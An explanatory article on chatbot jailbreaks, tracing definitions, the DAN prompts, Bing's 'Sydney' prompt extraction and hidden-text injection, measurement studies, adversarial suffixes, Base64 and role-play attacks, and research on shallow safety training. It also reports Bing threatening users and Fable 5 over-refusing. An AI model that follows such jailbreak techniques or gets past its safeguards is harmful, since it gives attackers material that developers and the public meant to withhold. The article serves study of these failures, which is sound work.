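# Jailbreaks of widely used chatbots and the stress-testing research they prompted

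## What is a jailbreak of a chatbot?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a chatbot to do something its developer built safeguards to prevent. The attacker rarely needs more than an ordinary account, since the attack is text typed into the chat. Some people jailbreak chatbots for fun, and others want help with things the developer forbids. Researchers and AI companies also attack chatbots to find failures before someone else exploits them, which they call stress-testing or red teaming.

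### From language model to chatbot

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result. A 300-word reply takes several hundred such rounds. Nothing in this process marks which parts of the text are instructions and which are data, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many attacks to the lack of separate channels for the two.

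NIST uses OpenAI's InstructGPT to illustrate how developers turn a language model into an assistant. In pre-training, they collect an enormous amount of internet text, much of it poor, and adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well. The resulting base model does little more than continue text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common online. The developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of good answers, so that it continues a question with an answer. Next, people compare replies and mark the better ones. The developers train a second model on these comparisons to score replies, then use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot produce replies that score well.

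Safety training uses the same methods to teach the model which requests to refuse. Its examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and its scoring favours refusing those requests and answering acceptable ones. In a typical case, Anthropic trains its Claude models to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons, according to its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). A refusal is therefore, like any other reply, a sequence of tokens that training has made likely after a certain kind of request. The model may still know the chemistry it learned in pre-training, and NIST describes attackers who try to recover capabilities that the later stages suppressed.

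A company that releases a model to the public adds further layers of protection against misuse. A system prompt contains written instructions that the developer, or a business building on the model, places before the conversation, usually where the user can't see them. Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that check inputs or outputs and block whatever they rate as harmful. Anthropic also lists access controls, which limit who may use a model, and offline monitoring, which looks for misuse afterward. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, the request goes to an older, less capable model instead. All of these measures, including safety training, are called "safeguards".

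To a user, a request blocked by the provider's system can look much like one refused by the model itself. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Berkeley nonprofit FAR.AI, distinguished the two. It sent harmful requests, without any added trick, to four leading models and recorded how often the provider's system rejected a request before the model had produced anything. For Claude Fable 5, the share was 100% in every domain. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's system rejected nearly all the biological requests at that stage but none of the requests about cyberattacks. Gemini still complied with none of the cyberattack requests, presumably because the model itself refused them, so an attacker would face a different obstacle in each domain.

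### A shop's assistant

As a hypothetical example of these layers, a shop puts a chatbot on its website. Its system prompt instructs it to help customers and never to discuss a rival shop. As a precaution, a classifier also scans each reply for mentions of the rival before the customer sees it.

A customer asks whether the rival's kettles are cheaper (the request), and the assistant answers that it can only help with the shop's own products (the refusal). The customer then asks for a scene from a play in which two neighbours argue about where to buy a kettle, and the assistant writes one that names the rival, which its instructions forbade (the bypass). But the classifier detects the rival's name in the draft, and the customer gets a stock apology instead (the block).

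People disagree about whether the customer has jailbroken the assistant if the model writes the comparison but the classifier blocks it. In that case the model failed to refuse, but the shop's system as a whole still kept the comparison from the customer. If the customer then found a phrasing that also got past the classifier, and the comparison appeared on the screen, few people would dispute calling it a jailbreak.

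### The word and its definitions

The term "jailbreak" was used in computing before it was applied to chatbots. On Unix-like systems, a "jail" confines a program to one part of the file system, and the term may have started with tools for breaking out of it. It took on its modern meaning when iPhone owners removed Apple's limits on what their phones could run. Owners of games consoles did the same, and in 2011 Sony sued George Hotz for jailbreaking the PlayStation 3. Jailbreaking a phone changes the software on the owner's device, whereas a jailbreak prompt typed into a chatbot normally leaves the model unchanged, so it still refuses other users.

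FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a jailbreak as "any technique that gets past these safeguards", where the safeguards are refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers. Anthropic, writing in July 2026, called jailbreaks "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards", which limits the term to prompting. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in the American nonprofit's public catalogue of attack techniques, has the broadest definition of these three. It covers anything that induces a model to ignore or override its safety behaviour or guardrails, including altering the model's weights (its parameters) or removing the safety mechanisms outright. NIST's glossary defines a jailbreak as an attack *intended* to circumvent restrictions, so a failed attempt would seem to qualify.

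Under the "and/or" in MITRE's definition, the customer's play was a jailbreak as soon as the model wrote it. FAR.AI's one-line definition does not specify whether a technique must get past one safeguard or all of them. In FAR.AI's testing, however, Timm and colleagues count an attempt as successful only when the complete system returns a harmful response, so a draft that a filter stops would not count.

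Anthropic used an even stricter definition in June 2026, when a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that nearly all language models have long been vulnerable to being coaxed past their conversational refusals. It said a true jailbreak has to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help towards something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. The security writer Bruce Schneier used the word in its everyday sense when he wrote, in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), that users had got round the model's restriction on cyberattacks almost at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of that month, uses the word more loosely than the company's earlier definition allowed, describing as "minor"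 jailbreaks those that get past a classifier but reach only material that is very unlikely to do harm.

The strict reading suits a company that wants to know whether its product is dangerous, because nobody receives text that a classifier stops. It suits other cases badly, because the model's refusal is also a safeguard and sometimes the only one. A business that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, has only the classifiers it chooses to install. Much of the disagreement would disappear if people who report a jailbreak also said which safeguard failed.

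### Prompt injection, altered models and plain answers

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, a term that the programmer Simon Willison popularised in 2022. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application built around a model. Prompt injection requires joining untrusted text to a trusted prompt that the application's developer wrote. It is named after SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

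Jailbreaks differ most clearly from what NIST calls indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will read while working for someone else. For example, a job applicant might use white text to hide an instruction in a CV for the screening model to rate it highly. The victim is the employer using the model, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

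Direct prompt injection, where the user types the hostile text, is harder to separate from jailbreaking. The shop's rule about its rival was in a system prompt and the model's safety training was not involved, so the customer's play was a prompt injection by Willison's test. NIST counts system prompts among the restrictions that a jailbreak may circumvent, so under its categories the play would be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection. A request for weapons instructions is easier to classify, because safety training teaches the model to refuse it whatever the system prompt contains. NIST has a separate term, prompt extraction, for coaxing a chatbot into revealing its system prompt. Anthropic puts this outside the scope of its safeguards because the company publishes its own system prompts.

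Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals without a jailbreak prompt, either by training it a little further or by editing its parameters directly. By May 2026, a free tool could do this to Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 3 in minutes on consumer hardware. MITRE classifies such changes as jailbreaking, while NIST has a separate term for the training route, "fine-tuning circumvention". The distinction is useful because a jailbreak prompt has to work against whatever safeguards the developer is running that day, while an altered model keeps answering plainly worded questions it used to refuse. Anyone can use the altered model once they download it, and the developer cannot patch the copies.

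A model that answers a plainly worded harmful request has failed to refuse, but it has not been jailbroken, because the user did nothing to bypass its safeguards. A test that does not measure how often this happens will overstate the effect of jailbreaks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) therefore measured both kinds of failure in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test from an industry benchmarking group. They gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful prompts in eleven hazard categories, first unaltered and then reworked with known jailbreak techniques. The models gave unsafe replies 11.08% of the time to the plain prompts and 18.65% of the time under attack, though both rates may be too high because the automated judges tended to mark safe replies as unsafe. Three of the eight models gave slightly fewer unsafe replies under attack. The researchers do not know why, but one possibility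 they raise is that those models had learned to reject anything that looked like a jailbreak.

Timm and colleagues ran a similar check on the leading commercial models, making each request ten times, like a naive user who keeps asking until the model complies. Of 180 technical requests about weapons and cyberattacks, Grok 4.5 answered 15 at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. No model complied with any of 180 further requests that made the harmful purpose obvious. Almost all the help an attacker gets from these models on such requests must therefore be due to the jailbreak.

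### From minor to universal

Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they let a user do. Anthropic sorts them by how far they get past its classifiers, which it deliberately sets to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this buffer the safety margin. The drawback is that harmless requests are refused, which is called over-refusal, and users of Fable 5 met a good deal of it. The benefit is that a trick that barely gets past the classifier unlocks only requests within the buffer, not anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. If the shop's classifier blocked all talk of other businesses as a precaution, getting the assistant to mention the bakery next door would be a minor jailbreak.

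A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else. In the shop, it would be a wording that got the chatbot to make the forbidden comparison for kettles but not for toasters. Anthropic usually rates a narrow jailbreak that unblocks a harmful behaviour as low to moderate in severity, because its narrowness limits what the attacker can do. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most of the harmful requests in a domain. In the shop, it would be a wording that got the chatbot to answer any question about the rival.

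A jailbreak's breadth matters because serious harm usually takes more than one answer. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who works on safeguards at the UK's AI Security Institute, contrasts a chatbot that once said something toxic with a "recipe" for consistently getting accurate, harmful information out of it through a process that requires many exchanges. Someone who needs a new trick for every question works much more slowly and gives the developer more chances to notice through monitoring.

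*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI's full test has 72 requests per domain, so the threshold is about 54. Anthropic has used a looser wording, "consistent attack strategies that work across many queries", with no number attached. A technique that worked on half the requests about chemical weapons would not meet FAR.AI's threshold but might well meet Anthropic's definition, so a finding of "no universal jailbreak" does not mean quite the same thing from both organisations. The finding also depends on how each organisation decides that a single attempt has succeeded.

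FAR.AI applies its threshold for a "universal" jailbreak to one model and one domain at a time, so a jailbreak that qualifies for cyberattacks on one company's chatbot may not work for biology or on another company's chatbot. NIST calls an attack that carries over from one model to another "transferable."

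## How were jailbreaks found in public chatbots, and why did researchers take them up?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. OpenAI (2022) credited "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's comparisons of replies. The company also admitted that the model would sometimes follow harmful instructions, and that it might claim not to know an answer but give it correctly when the question was slightly rephrased. It asked users to report harmful outputs, particularly those that could occur in ordinary, non-adversarial use, but many of the first users were more interested in provoking such outputs deliberately.

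### The first weeks

People broke ChatGPT's safety features in less than a day, according to *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features*, a post on the forum LessWrong. On 4 December, Willison (2022) was already treating requests for crime ideas as a pastime in *A new AI game*.

Almost a week after the release, the LessWrong author collected the known methods and retried them. One was to tell ChatGPT to switch to an unsafe mode. This had worked on 4 December, but ChatGPT now replied that it had only its default mode. The author still listed the method as partially patched.

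Some specialists had expected this. Earlier in 2022, Anthropic had 324 crowd workers attack a similar assistant, and its own staff found that asking the model to play a malevolent character could produce harmful replies. The blog Astral Codex Ten compared ChatGPT with a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory that had tried to train a story-writing model never to include violence. The training made violent scenes less likely, but clever prompts could still produce them. The blogger thought OpenAI was now running the same experiment in public, with far more people looking for a way around the training.

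### "Do Anything Now"

The best-known early jailbreak was a long prompt that told ChatGPT to play DAN, short for "do anything now", a character to whom OpenAI's rules did not apply. *'Jailbreaks' bring out the evil side of chatbots*, in Science News Explores, reports that someone posted the prompt on Reddit within a month of ChatGPT's release. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) date the earliest copy in their collection to 8 January 2023, so either the first version appeared slightly later than Science News Explores reports or their search missed it.

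Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* reported that DAN 5.0 appeared on Reddit on 4 February 2023, and that DAN 6.0 and SAM ("Simple DAN") followed on 7 February. Version 5.0 added a game in which the character lost points whenever ChatGPT refused a request, and ceased to exist when it ran out. Its creator wrote that this could "scare" the chatbot into saying almost anything.

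Users got slurs, conspiracy theories, endorsements of violence and ruder jokes with these prompts, but the results were uneven. When Vice's reporter tried the method, ChatGPT accepted the role but declined to say the worst word DAN knew. When the reporter asked for a government secret, ChatGPT said it had no access to classified information, and a jailbreak could not have given it that access.

The creator of DAN 6.0 said he disliked what he saw as political bias in ChatGPT, wanted to help programmers by exposing its failures, and wanted to remind people that there is always a way round rules that restrict freedom. Others wrote jailbreaks for fun. Rachel Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, profiled Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student who ran a website called Jailbreak Chat. Albert gathered prompts from Reddit and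 elsewhere, and visitors voted on how well they worked. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that jailbreakers belonged to a tradition that goes back to the phone hackers of the 1950s.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models but would warn, suspend or ban those who kept sending prompts that broke its rules. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reposted one of Albert's jailbreak posts and wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason for releasing the models. He was also considering a bounty programme.

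OpenAI also used jailbreaks to train ChatGPT. According to an *MIT Technology Review* account quoted by Willison (2023), one chatbot attacked another, and OpenAI added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data in the hope that the model would learn to ignore them. A prompt on Albert's site that asked ChatGPT to play an evil confidant worked only occasionally on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, expected "sort of a race", in which updates would disable some jailbreaks and users would find others. The computer scientist Bo Li said in Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* that "it's never possible to patch every hole".

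### Bing Chat and "Sydney"

On 7 February 2023, the day DAN 6.0 appeared, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine, built on an early version of GPT-4. Within days, users had tricked it into revealing its system prompt, a technique called prompt extraction. The prompt included the chatbot's internal codename, Sydney, and an instruction not to disclose it.

In *Is Bing too belligerent?*, the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien wrote that Bing's chatbot might insult people's looks, threaten their reputations or compare them to Adolf Hitler. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, had a two-hour conversation with the chatbot in which it wrote that it loved him. GeekWire reported that Roose was too unsettled to sleep afterwards.

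Microsoft attributed much of this to long conversations. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing, the company explained that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its intended tone. Very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft then limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day. The five-turn cap affected few people, since the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, but some of the others were furious.

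The Sydney episode was only partly a jailbreak. Roose pressed the chatbot on purpose, but Microsoft's explanation suggests that a long conversation could go wrong without any trick. The episode still belongs in this history because the failures were so public and Microsoft's quickest remedy was to shorten conversations. Bing could also read web pages, which gave people a new way to manipulate it. Riedl added a line in invisible white text to his own site claiming that a fictional evil AI was one of his friends, and a day or two later he got Bing to repeat the claim.

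### Counting the prompts

Press reports could show that a prompt had worked once, but not how often it worked or for how long. Shen and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, set out to measure both. They gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in two public datasets. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mostly on users' own labels.

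Most of the people who posted jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts, 632 shared a jailbreak only once. Twenty-eight accounts continued for more than 100 days, and the most prolific, on Discord, refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days. Jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts, and were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT. Longer prompts were not clearly more successful.

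The researchers also grouped prompts with nearly the same wording into 131 clusters, which they call "communities". About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts, and these circulated for 42 days on average, compared with 208 days for the eleven larger ones. One of the eleven took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users had asked one another not to post its prompts publicly, where they might attract attention.

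To test the prompts, Shen and colleagues took five from each of the eleven larger clusters. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 uses that OpenAI's policy restricted, from malware to legal advice. They then tried every question five times with every prompt. An attempt succeeded if the model answered the question instead of refusing or only describing the topic. The table shows the share of questions that each model answered.

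| Model (developer) | No jailbreak | Average of 55 jailbreaks | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu AI) | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The averages should be read with care, because the models answered many of these "forbidden" questions without any jailbreak. GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the plain questions about political lobbying and slightly fewer with a jailbreak, partly because some jailbreaks had it play characters who weren't interested in writing campaign emails. The effect of jailbreaks is clearer for questions about illegal activity. GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% of those when Shen and colleagues asked them plainly, 51.7% with an average jailbreak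 and all of them with the best one.

Five of the prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been publicly available online for over 240 days. A prompt can stay online long after it has stopped working, so tests on three dated versions of GPT-3.5 give better evidence of how long the prompts remained effective. The average success rate was 68.5% on the version of 1 March 2023 and 67.1% on that of 13 June, but only 10.3% on that of 6 November.

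This seems to conflict with February reports that OpenAI was disabling each new DAN within days. One possible reason is that Shen and colleagues tested the models through OpenAI's interface for programmers, while the hobbyists used the ChatGPT website, which may have had additional filters.

The November version still answered about 41% of the questions when they came without a jailbreak, so it had not become stricter about the questions themselves. But when a familiar jailbreak came first, it refused even to add 1 and 1. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the jailbreak prompts. The safeguard was easy to get around. The most effective prompt now worked 47.7% of the time, but 85.7% after the researchers changed a tenth of its words. Three prompts from the smaller clusters still worked more than 80% of the time unchanged.

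### Attacks that carry over

Until mid-2023, people wrote nearly all successful chatbot jailbreaks by hand. That July, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a program that searches for them automatically. The program adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request and keeps changing the string to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. To find promising changes, it calculates how each one would affect the model's probabilities. This calculation requires the model's parameters, so the program can run only on open-weight models.

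The researchers looked for strings that worked on many requests and on several small open models at once, then tried them on commercial models whose parameters they had never seen. Without an attack, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of 388 harmful requests, GPT-4 with 8%, and the Claude and PaLM 2 models with none. When they tried several strings on each request and counted a success if any of them worked, the rate rose to 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 66% for PaLM 2, 47.9% for the first Claude and 46.9% for GPT-4, but only 2.1% for Claude 2. The paper gives somewhat different figures for the two GPT models elsewhere.

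That spread affects how far the finding generalizes. The high figure for GPT-3.5 may partly reflect its similarity to Vicuna, the main model on which Zou and colleagues developed the strings. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, and attacks tend to transfer well between a model and its imitators. An attempt on PaLM 2 counted as successful if any of eight responses complied. The researchers suspected that a filter in Claude 2's chat interface was stopping some requests before they reached the model, and in one case they got past it by starting with a word game. Manual effort also still helped. One of the researchers reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending no more than 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of them through.

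Even so, the result showed that a company could keep its model's parameters secret and still be open to an attack that someone had prepared on a free model. The researchers had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about the method before publication, and the companies could block the particular strings. But Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told Cade Metz (2023) of the *New York Times*, "You can create as many of these attacks as you want". Somesh Jha, a security researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Google, called the paper "a game changer".

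Jailbreaking also gave machine-learning researchers a familiar kind of problem, with a quantity to optimise, a set of test requests, and a score for comparing methods. On Meta's Llama 2, for example, Zou and colleagues found a single string that worked on 84% of requests it had not been developed on, compared with 35% for the best earlier method. Researchers also studied hand-written prompts. For *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), they studied how humans write jailbreaks, with 92 participants of varied expertise, then used what they learned to build a prototype that generated jailbreaks automatically.

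### The precedent of image recognition

Several of these researchers had seen a similar problem in image classifiers. Since about 2013, computer scientists had known that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make a classifier give a completely different answer. They call such inputs adversarial examples. An adversarial example that fools one classifier often fools others, and a single pattern of changes can work on many pictures. Zou and colleagues had now shown both properties in chatbots.

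Defences against adversarial examples had a poor record. The most effective was to attack a classifier during training and teach it the right answers. Other methods, which Kolter had worked on, offered mathematical guarantees. According to Zou and colleagues, hardly anyone used the best defences, because they took too much computing, made the classifier worse on ordinary pictures and usually protected it against only a narrow kind of attack. Programs meant to detect adversarial examples had done no better, and Nicholas Carlini, another of the paper's authors, had helped to defeat ten such methods in 2017.

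The comparison with image classifiers has limits. Automatic searches for jailbreaks are harder because text changes a whole token at a time, whereas a picture can change by tiny degrees. Earlier attempts on safety-trained chatbots, including one in which Carlini took part, had largely failed for that reason. Defenders can also spot a request that ends in gibberish much more easily than a few altered pixels. But someone jailbreaking a chatbot can type anything, while someone attacking an image classifier usually has to keep the picture looking the same. The history of image recognition gave researchers good reason to doubt that the next patch would be a general defence, though it didn't prove that chatbots would never get one.

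### Why the research grew

Public chatbot failures were one reason researchers began studying jailbreaks, since the early papers cite them. *Jailbroken* (2023) opens by citing the ChatGPT jailbreaks that had spread on social media as evidence that models remain vulnerable after developers have hardened them. Shen and colleagues mention a Reddit forum for jailbreaking ChatGPT that gained 12,800 members in six months.

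Because OpenAI's model refused most plain questions about crime, it was natural to infer that it would also refuse the same requests when they were worded differently. The jailbreaks undermined that inference, though they did not clearly contradict OpenAI, which had promised only fewer harmful outputs. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face, who spoke to Vice at the time of the DAN prompts, thought the jailbreaks showed that safety measures added after a model has learned from toxic text are "inherently limited". He thought that choosing the training data more carefully might work better but would cost much more.

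Experiments had also become easier to run. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could attack one of the world's most capable models, and hobbyists had posted more than a thousand prompts that researchers could test. Open models mattered even more for automated attacks. ChatGLM and Vicuna came out in March 2023 and Dolly in April, all of them small compared with the commercial models. An attack like that of Zou and colleagues, published in July, would have been much harder to develop a year earlier, when there were few open chatbots to practise on. The timing suggests that easier experiments helped draw researchers to jailbreaks, though this evidence is circumstantial.

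Governments took an interest early. In May 2023, *White House is working with hackers to 'jailbreak' ChatGPT's safeguards* (O'Brien, 2023) reported on American plans to have outsiders test chatbots. Two months later, Jha told Metz that legislation might follow if researchers kept finding such weaknesses. Users had already been posting jailbreaks for months by then, so official demand can't explain how the research began. The large developers' safety frameworks, which tie a model's release to evidence about its safeguards, followed from the autumn of 2023. Government interest and these frameworks better explain why the work continued and why companies began to pay for it.

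Rising stakes were also mostly a forecast in 2023. Brockman wrote that spring that they would "go up a *lot* over time". Smith, a writer for the technology site BGR, quoted Matt Fredrikson, who had worked on the transfer attacks, as saying that people could do only limited harm by breaking the chatbots of the day. Fredrikson was more concerned about future models that could act semi-autonomously. The jailbreaks in the news then produced racist jokes, lock-picking advice and, in one case on GPT-4, instructions for a Molotov cocktail. By June 2026, the argument over Fable 5 was about help with bioweapons and cyberattacks.

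## Why does safety training leave openings?

By mid-2023, people had shared hundreds of jailbreaks, but nobody had a general explanation of why they worked. Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, offered one in *Jailbroken*, which researchers still use as a starting point. They attributed jailbreaks to two features of chatbot training, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Later researchers examined the internals of open-weight models to see what safety training changes, and one group proved a theorem about what it cannot achieve.

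### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Developers train a chatbot to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These objectives seldom conflict in ordinary use, but a jailbreaker can write a prompt in which they do. In one attack that Wei and colleagues studied, the user makes a harmful request and asks the model to begin its reply with a phrase of agreement. The phrase looks harmless, and training discourages the model from refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes it. The model is then unlikely to refuse the request, because in its training text, people who have just agreed to something rarely decline it in the next sentence.

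The researchers tested this explanation by changing only the detail that was supposed to matter. GPT-4 answered seven of 32 harmful requests with the agreeable opening, but only two when a neutral greeting replaced it. Another attack, which ruled out the usual wording of a refusal, worked on eight requests, but on none when the researchers reversed its rules to invite apologies. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the attacks depended on what the instructions said, not just on their being odd.

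Mismatched generalization arises because pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms that its safety training did not cover. The clearest example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 had learned the encoding during pre-training, and it answered 11 of the 32 requests when they were written in Base64. The weaker GPT-3.5 answered one, mostly because it could not read the rest. Greater capability created an opening in GPT-4 that GPT-3.5 lacked, but it did not make every attack more effective, since role-play worked better on GPT-3.5.

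Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They read the replies themselves and counted any on-topic answer as a success, without checking its accuracy. Combinations of simple tricks worked best. The strongest succeeded on 94% of the requests to GPT-4, and another succeeded on 84% of those to Claude. For every request, at least one method worked on each model. The researchers then tested the three best methods on 317 new requests that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when asked plainly. At least one of the three succeeded on 96% of these requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

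Claude's results also show that a targeted fix may achieve little. Anthropic had apparently trained the model to refuse harmful role-play. Every role-play attack on it failed, and it even refused a harmless request framed the same way, but other kinds of attack still worked.

Wei and colleagues argued that bigger models and more data would not close the openings in safety training. The training itself has competing objectives. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, for instance, it rewarded good replies but also penalised the model for drifting too far from the original language model. More capable models can also handle new kinds of input, which safety training must then cover. The researchers concluded that safety mechanisms would have to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

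Their evidence for the two causes is indirect, as they acknowledged, because they could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described these failures as insufficiently understood and called the two causes a prominent hypothesis. The theory is also better at explaining a jailbreak afterwards than at predicting one. The agreeable opening worked on about a fifth of the requests to GPT-4 and on none of those to Claude, and an attacker could not have predicted that from the theory.

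### Sorting the attacks

The two causes do give a useful way to sort the known families of attack. Several depend mainly on competing objectives:

- Role-play, including the DAN prompts, sets the instruction to stay in character against the training to refuse.
- A claimed purpose, such as teaching or research, makes the request look like one that a helpful assistant should answer.
- Gradual conversation begins with acceptable requests and moves towards a forbidden one, so that a refusal would break with the replies the model has already given.

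Others depend mainly on mismatched generalization:

- Disguised wording, from synonyms to ciphers, keeps the meaning of a request but removes the phrasing that safety training made familiar.
- Little-used languages take a request to places where the model can still follow it but has probably seen few examples of refusal.
- Unusual formats, such as a request for computer-readable data, lead the model away from the prose in which it learned to refuse.
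- Long contexts surround the request with so much other material that the prompt no longer resembles a typical safety-training example.

The boundary between the two groups is loose. A long context can also establish a pattern that the model then continues, which is closer to competing objectives. The automatically generated strings of Zou and colleagues fit both groups, since the search looks for strings that make the model begin its reply agreeably, and the results are gibberish unlike anything in ordinary training data. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model may withstand several techniques one at a time but fail when an attacker combines them, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training.

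### The first few words of a reply

If a chatbot is unlikely to refuse once its reply has begun with agreement, safety training must depend heavily on the opening words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured this dependence in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* by comparing two chatbots of about seven billion parameters, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, with the base models they were made from. On 330 harmful requests, the Llama chatbot began with one of two stock refusals 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma chatbot began with a single stock phrase 96.7% of the time.

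The researchers then gave the base models, which had no safety training, the first few words of a refusal and let them continue. Without those words, the Llama base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. With them, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The Gemma base model's rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A base model can thus finish a refusal quite well but lacks the tendency to start one.

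Safety training could therefore change only the start of a response. To test this, Qi and colleagues fed harmful answers to each chatbot and its base model, one token at a time, and compared their probabilities for the next token. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. The researchers call this "shallow" safety alignment.

Shallow training can look successful because it makes a model less likely to start a harmful reply. The probability of a complete harmful reply is the probability that the model starts it multiplied by the probability that it continues once it has started. Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer half the time and always finishes it. Training that cuts the chance of starting to one in a thousand also cuts complete harmful replies to one in a thousand, even if the model would still finish every answer it started. The model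 would look very safe in an ordinary test, but a jailbreaker who got it past the start would still get the full answer.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the usual training methods never penalise the shortcut of making only the first few words of a reply safe. People who write example replies do not start giving harmful instructions and then stop to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it has little chance to learn to recover from one.

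Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a further, mathematical reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor. After "I cannot", the base model already predicts the rest of a refusal fairly well, so training mostly changes how the reply begins. Their proof assumes that the model becomes almost certain of each next token. In the two Llama models they measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off nearer one half. They consider that high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible. The measurements therefore support a weaker version of the proof. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise attributes the problem to a training signal that weakens as the reply goes on.

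The best evidence that shallowness causes jailbreaks comes from trying to remove it. When Qi and colleagues supplied the start of a harmful answer, the Llama chatbot went on to produce harmful content up to 57.0% of the time. They then trained it further on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and turns into a refusal, along with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness, and the rate fell to 4.5% or less. Strings of the kind that Zou and colleagues developed also worked less often. Their success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. The model's score on a general test of helpfulness dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Shallowness seems to be a large part of the explanation but not all of it, since the strings still worked almost one time in five.

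Anyone with a model's weights can easily remove its refusals, partly because safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A very small amount of further training on harmful examples raised the Llama chatbot's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, and it changed the first few tokens most.

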